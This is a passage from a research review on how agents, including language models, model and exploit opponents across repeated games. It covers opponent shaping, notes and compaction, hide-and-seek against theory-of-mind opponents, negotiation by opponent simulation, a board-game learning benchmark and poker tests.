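Most of these agents rely on an opponent keeping the same strategy for at least several matches. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) points out that if the opponent is learning too, a model based on its past play always lags behind. The paper's method tries to predict how the opponent will adapt by working out its best response to the agent's current policy, then considering further rounds of reasoning by both sides. It combines these predictions, weighting each by how well it matches the opponent's actual play.

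An agent also influences what its opponent learns. For example, always playing paper gives an opponent who favors rock a reason to switch to scissors. The sumo method treated the opponent's changes as independent of the robot's actions. Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a term to the update for how the agent's current policy affects the opponent's future policy, so an action that wins now but helps the opponent learn a better strategy receives less credit.

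OMIS earned more reward than Meta-MAPG in Jing and colleagues' tests, but Meta-MAPG couldn't use its main advantage there, which is influencing how opponents change their play. The opponents switched between fixed strategies at random, regardless of what the agent did. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that OMIS might struggle against an opponent who keeps learning.

Opponent shaping goes further by deliberately steering the other player's learning. A simple human version is Galfond's advice to exploit a bluffing opponent only partly, so that the opponent does not notice. M-FOS, one of the methods that *SOM* (2026) reviews, learns to influence an opponent over a long period without an explicit model of the game. Much of this research concerns games in which both players can gain, where an agent may steer the other towards cooperation, so it applies less to beating a rival.

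Training opponents need to vary here too, because people learn at different speeds. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) trains a rule for updating a policy, not just a policy. In a coin-collecting game, the training opponents include some with fixed strategies and others that learn, one of them at anywhere from half to twice the normal rate. In the final stage, 30% of the opponents are agents trained to exploit the rule.

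This training still differs greatly from a series against a person, who can change tactics after a single loss. The learning opponents play 512 games between updates and make only 15 updates.

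## Language-model agents: histories, notes and simulated opponents

Agents trained to adapt need practice against many opponents in the same game. A general-purpose language model can skip that stage because it can read about earlier matches in plain text and change its play immediately, without updating its weights. In principle, this removes the main obstacle to learning between matches, but many models given records of earlier matches have learned little from them.

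### Keeping an opponent in the text

The simplest method is to put the full record of past play into the model's input, as Wang and colleagues did within each game of rock-paper-scissors. The model can instead write notes after each match and read them before the next. Notes are shorter than the full record and can contain conclusions as well as events.

A language-model agent can lose information about an opponent at several points. The model's input has a maximum length, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors fit easily, but the input in a long poker session can exceed 100,000 tokens, according to Vals AI's *Poker Agent*. When the input fills up, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary might record that an opponent bluffs a lot but leave out that the bluffs come only after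 a big loss. Notes can leave out the same kind of detail, and the model may also ignore or misread them when the next match starts.

Even a complete record of past matches does not guarantee that a language model will learn from them. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash haggled over the price of an item 20 times. In the standard version, the seller has a production cost of 43 and the buyer a budget of 63, and neither knows the other's number. A deal at 50 earns the seller 7 and the buyer 13, and without a deal both get nothing. The researchers let the models see all their earlier negotiations and asked them to reflect on these and improve. The researchers also tried 49 combinations of instructions, such as telling one side to be cunning and the other to insist on fairness. In most of them,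 a model earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

The players may have learned even though their rewards stayed flat. Once they agree to a deal, whatever one gains in price the other loses, so their rewards wouldn't change if both improved at the same rate. But there was room to do better, since using the same record differently raised the rewards considerably.

### Hide-and-seek against opponents with known beliefs

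Xie and colleagues designed their hide-and-seek game to find out where this kind of learning fails. In each round, both players choose one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. A player who chooses at random averages 0 against any opponent. A positive average over many matches therefore means the model exploited its opponent, and a negative one means the opponent exploited the model. Each test consisted of 20 matches of 50 rounds.

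Three of the six main opponents follow simple rules. One favors a particular place, one gradually comes to prefer choices that have worked, and one repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The other three reason about the player and are named for theory of mind (ToM), the ability to infer what others believe. ToM0 estimates how often the player chooses each place. ToM1 allows for a player who is estimating ToM1's choices in the same way, and ToM2 allows for a player who reasons as ToM1 does. Because the opponents are programs, the researchers knew each ToM opponent's exact estimates of the player at any moment, and how likely it was to choose each place next.

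The open model Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 13 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 16 as hider, worse than a version with 3 billion parameters. But against the opponent that switches after a loss, it won 49 of the 50 rounds in every match of one set of 20, for a score of 48 each time. It found a fixed habit almost at once, but an opponent that was learning about it could still outguess it.

The researchers also asked models to write down the opponent's strategy, its likely next choice and the best reply before acting. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against ToM2 by 9 points per match. Its score as seeker rose by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. The same request lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 27 to 32 points per match against the opponent that switches after a loss. Some of the older hider prompts contained a confusing phrase, but the drop was nearly as large in the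 seeker role, where the prompts did not contain it.

Writing out the steps can go wrong, as it did with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. A seeker wants to match the opponent's choice, but when the model played seeker, the reply it named as best matched its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, compared with about 500 expected from tossing a coin. For example, it might predict that the opponent would go left and then name right as the best reply.

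### When someone else does the inference

To separate inference from action, Xie and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 six recorded ten-round matches and asked it to choose an action for every round after the first, 54 decisions in all. The model picked the best action 36 times (66.7%) when it used its own estimate of what the opponent believed about it, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers replaced that estimate with the opponent's true belief.

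Since guessing would be right about half the time, the model's own inference closed only a third of the gap between chance and perfect play. Giving the model the true belief improved its choices by an average of 0.19 points per round. It did much worse with a belief from an unrelated match, so the improvement came from the correct information and not just from having a number.

These figures describe the model's choices in recorded matches, where those choices could not change what happened next. A real player also wouldn't know the opponent's true belief. The result shows that GPT-5.4 could act well on a correct belief, but no people took the test, so it is unknown how close a good human player would come to 96.3%.

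GPT-5.4 could do the arithmetic. When it had the exact rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs, it calculated the probability of the opponent's next choice to within 0.001 at 52 of the 54 points. It struggled when it had to work out from the moves alone what kind of opponent it was facing. In a follow-up with 24 more matches, its estimates of the opponent's belief typically missed by about 16 percentage points, while answering "50%" every time would have missed by 11.

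The recorded rounds contained useful evidence. A separate predictor, given the same rounds, estimated the probability of the opponent's next choice with a typical error of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4. But the predictor had trained on other matches of the same game, so it started with information about how such opponents tend to behave. This fits the earlier finding that good initial guesses matter more for learning speed than a long record.

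Notes written by the model itself did not make up for the missing experience. In a test on another six matches, GPT-5.4 received its own earlier estimates along with the list of rounds. Its forecasts improved in some conditions but not in others, and six matches are too few to tell whether the estimates helped. A large benefit would have been surprising, because rereading a poor estimate gives a model no new evidence about the opponent.

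This memory also covered only the completed rounds of the current match, and the paper describes nothing passing from one match to the next. The 20 live matches in each test were separate repetitions to reduce the effect of luck. The paper therefore helps explain why a language model may fail to infer an opponent's habit, but it does not test whether a model would remember one in later matches.

Training on examples of good replies partly fixed the problem, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model lost an average of 13.5 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won an average of 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. A related version still estimated the opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess of 50% would have. With only two choices, any forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the same action, so a model can play better without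 estimating its opponent's beliefs much more accurately.

The researchers also trained the model directly to forecast the opponent's choices, at first with a description of each opponent. When they removed the description, the squared error more than quadrupled. They then trained two versions further, one with the description in every example and one with it in only half. When neither version had a description, the second version's error was 32% lower than the first's. Its forecasts improved for ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse for the simpler ToM0. The forecasts were made on recorded matches, so it is still unclear how much they would help in live play.

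### Simulating the opponent before replying

Liu and colleagues tried to get more out of the record by having a language model play the part of the opponent. They based this on fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which a player counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. Counting works in rock-paper-scissors, but negotiators hardly ever send exactly the same message twice. The new method therefore replaces the counts with an imitation of the opponent. At each turn:

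1. A second language model reads all the earlier negotiations with this opponent, summarizes how the opponent behaves, and takes its role.
2. The agent thinks of several strategies, normally five, and writes a message for each.
3. Starting from each message, the agent and the simulated opponent play out the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the best result.

If the second model cannot confidently predict how the opponent would respond, it is instructed to assume the response that is best for the agent. This encourages the agent to try offers it has no experience with, risking at most one deal each time. It can then discover, for example, that a seller will accept a much lower price.

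Liu and colleagues compared opponent simulation with several other ways of using extra computation. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 each played buyer, seller and two roles in a game about exchanging resources. Opponent simulation gave the highest average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and role, although a few of the margins were tiny. It also came first in all six cases in which Gemini haggled with one of those models.

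Letting a model reason for longer was much less reliable and sometimes reduced its reward. Asking it to simulate all the negotiations within a single answer usually helped, but with one exception it helped less than simulating them separately. This may be because a separate opponent model is harder to bias towards results that favour the agent, though the experiments don't establish the reason.

The main cost is computation. These are the results for Gemini with different numbers of candidate messages:

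| Candidate messages per turn | Gain in average reward | Tokens used, compared with replying directly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 6 times |
| 4 | 12.1 | 11 times |
| 6 | 12.9 | 22 times |
| 8 | 11.6 | 26 times |
| 10 | 12.7 | 29 times |

Four candidates give nearly all of the benefit, and the small differences beyond that are within the noise. The simulations can run in parallel, so the opponent does not wait 11 times as long for a reply.

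Two results suggest that all this computation taught the agent about its opponent and did not just make it a better negotiator in general. As the record of negotiations grew, the simulated opponent became better at identifying the message that would have worked best against the real one. The agent also did well when the researchers drew a new production cost for the seller before every negotiation, so it had not merely memorized a price. Replacing the opponent partway through, as Cai and colleagues did in their study of notes, would be a more direct test.

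The simulation also has to be fairly accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that the agent misjudges a plan's value by at most the sum of the simulated opponent's errors over its remaining turns. If the opponent has five turns left and the simulation puts 5% of the probability on the wrong messages on each turn, the agent could misjudge the plan by up to 25% of the maximum reward.

A change of tactics would cause larger errors, because the second model imitates the opponent's average behavior so far. If a seller gave in easily ten times and then became stubborn, the model would still imitate a fairly soft seller. Fictitious play with some added randomness has a guarantee that covers opponents who change. But the guarantee concerns external regret, which ignores how an adaptive opponent would have reacted to different moves, and it applies to games with a fixed list of moves rather than to conversations.

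An agent can also use simulated opponents to prepare a strategy before the real contest begins. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays every side, repeatedly improving each side's strategy against the average of the others' earlier ones. Across 13 games and negotiations, the resulting strategies earned more on average than those from other methods and were harder to exploit. But they contain no information about the actual opponent, so the method is more like self-play than learning from past matches.

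### Partners who take turns

A player can also fail to use a habit that the other player is not trying to hide. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Elif Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in repeated games in which both players can gain by working together. AIwire describes the study in *Game Theory Reveals AI Still Struggles with Social Intelligence*.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays. The models often stopped cooperating permanently after a single betrayal, even when cooperation would have earned both players more. This works well against a rival who would betray them again, but with a partner who made one mistake, they would score higher by cooperating again.

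In the other game, two players want to go to the same event but prefer different ones. Suppose a player gets 2 points for meeting at the football match, 1 for meeting at the ballet and nothing for going alone, and the partner alternates between football and ballet. Always choosing football averages 1 point per round, while matching the partner averages 1.5. The models kept choosing their own preferred event even when the partner alternated, although alternation is one of the easiest patterns to predict.

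The models did much better when asked to consider the other player's point of view before choosing. They could probably already predict the other player's choices but did not use the prediction unless prompted. Current models are far stronger, so these failures may no longer occur.

Predicting the other side can help both players when both can gain from a trade. In Liu and colleagues' exchange game, each player holds a lot of a resource it values little and a small amount of one it values highly. The players' combined gain was greatest when both used opponent simulation.

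*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism about language models that meet repeatedly. It considers agents that infer one another's strategies from past play and gradually learn to respond well. Under certain conditions, these agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. One condition is that each agent must give the others' real strategies some probability from the start. The proof also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which every equilibrium requires random choices. It covers only long-run behavior in a game with no end, so it does not show that agents would learn something by the third match, as a person expects to.

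### Carrying lessons from one game to the next

Learning over a series also depends on carrying lessons from one complete game to another. The research organization Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The test has no opponent, so it measures whether a model can learn from its own experience, not whether it can exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

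Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current setup, in which a model plays the same opening section of the game ten times. Its score is the better of the last two attempts, out of 21 objectives, so it can use the first eight attempts to experiment. One attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours. It also fills a model's context window several times over, so specific lessons survive only in compaction summaries and the model's own notes.

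The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed no improvement by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 over 30 playthroughs. The models' basic tactics hardly changed. The game's main hazard is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, and a player choosing at random takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, so their days lasted about 8 rounds, compared with the expert's 15.

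The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each attempt, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice attempts. A player who always uses the same plan learns only how the opponent responds to that plan.

Better notes would have solved only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models a guide containing an experienced player's advice, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models' own notes were also often bad. An outside audit in July found that the models left contradictions uncorrected and filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. A model keeping similar notes about a poker player might write on one page that he folds to large bets and on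 another that he never folds.

Keeping more of the original record did not always help either. When the input could grow almost to its maximum length before compaction, Claude Fable 5 scored 12 percentage points higher, but GPT-5.5 scored 13 points lower. A model can apparently have too much history to work with, as GPT OSS 120B seemed to in rock-paper-scissors.

Newer models have improved on these results. To distinguish learning from general ability, Epoch AI now compares a model's score after ten attempts with its score in a separate run of only two. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 also improved substantially over ten playthroughs.

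The human comparison comes from 13 people who used a similar text interface and had up to 60 hours to play. Epoch AI measured their improvement from their first two attempts to their last two. The players knew the early attempts would not count, so some may not have tried their hardest at first, which would exaggerate their improvement. The remaining gap between people and the best models could be smaller than it appears.

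GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply because it worked out how to use a single card to bypass much of the game. Epoch AI banned the card to measure broader learning, although the best human player had used it too. This kind of progress resembles exploiting an opponent, where a player needs only one trick that keeps working. One team showed this by beating OpenAI Five ten times in a row.

These models could presumably keep equally useful notes about an opponent. That would be harder in one respect, because an opponent, unlike a wilderness, can change its behavior when a player starts to understand it.

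### Poker between language models

Poker should be a good test of an agent's ability to learn an opponent's weaknesses, since players meet for many hands and have habits that cost them money. Several recent contests have pitted language models against one another or against poker programs, but most of them don't measure this ability.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) has language models play poker against a program that approximates an equilibrium strategy. This program beat Slumbot, a former competition winner, by 194 mbb per hand. The benchmark is an excellent test of general poker skill, but the program has very few habits to exploit, so even a perfect learner would gain little from remembering earlier hands.

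Contests between language models offer more to exploit. Vals AI had 17 models play 20,000 hands of poker at tables of ten, partly to find out how they adapt to the play they have seen from one another. Google ran a two-player tournament in early 2026, and its *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) lists adapting to opponents' playing styles among the skills that poker is supposed to test. But ranking models by winnings doesn't separate this skill from the others that make a good poker player. There seems to be no published measure from either contest of whether a model did better against a particular opponent as they played more hands.

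A language model's basic weaknesses at a game may also hide any adaptation to its opponent. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a range of realistic poker tasks and found that they could not compete with traditional poker programs. The models relied on rules of thumb, got facts wrong, and sometimes acted against their own reasoning, as Qwen2.5-7B did in hide-and-seek. If a model correctly concludes that its opponent bluffs too much but folds anyway, its winnings won't show what it learned.

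Luck makes such learning even harder to detect. Provost and colleagues reduce its effect with AIVAT, a statistical method that corrects for chance without biasing the result and needs only about a tenth as many hands. With AIVAT, a difference between a model's early and late play that would normally take 10,000 hands to detect could take about 1,000.
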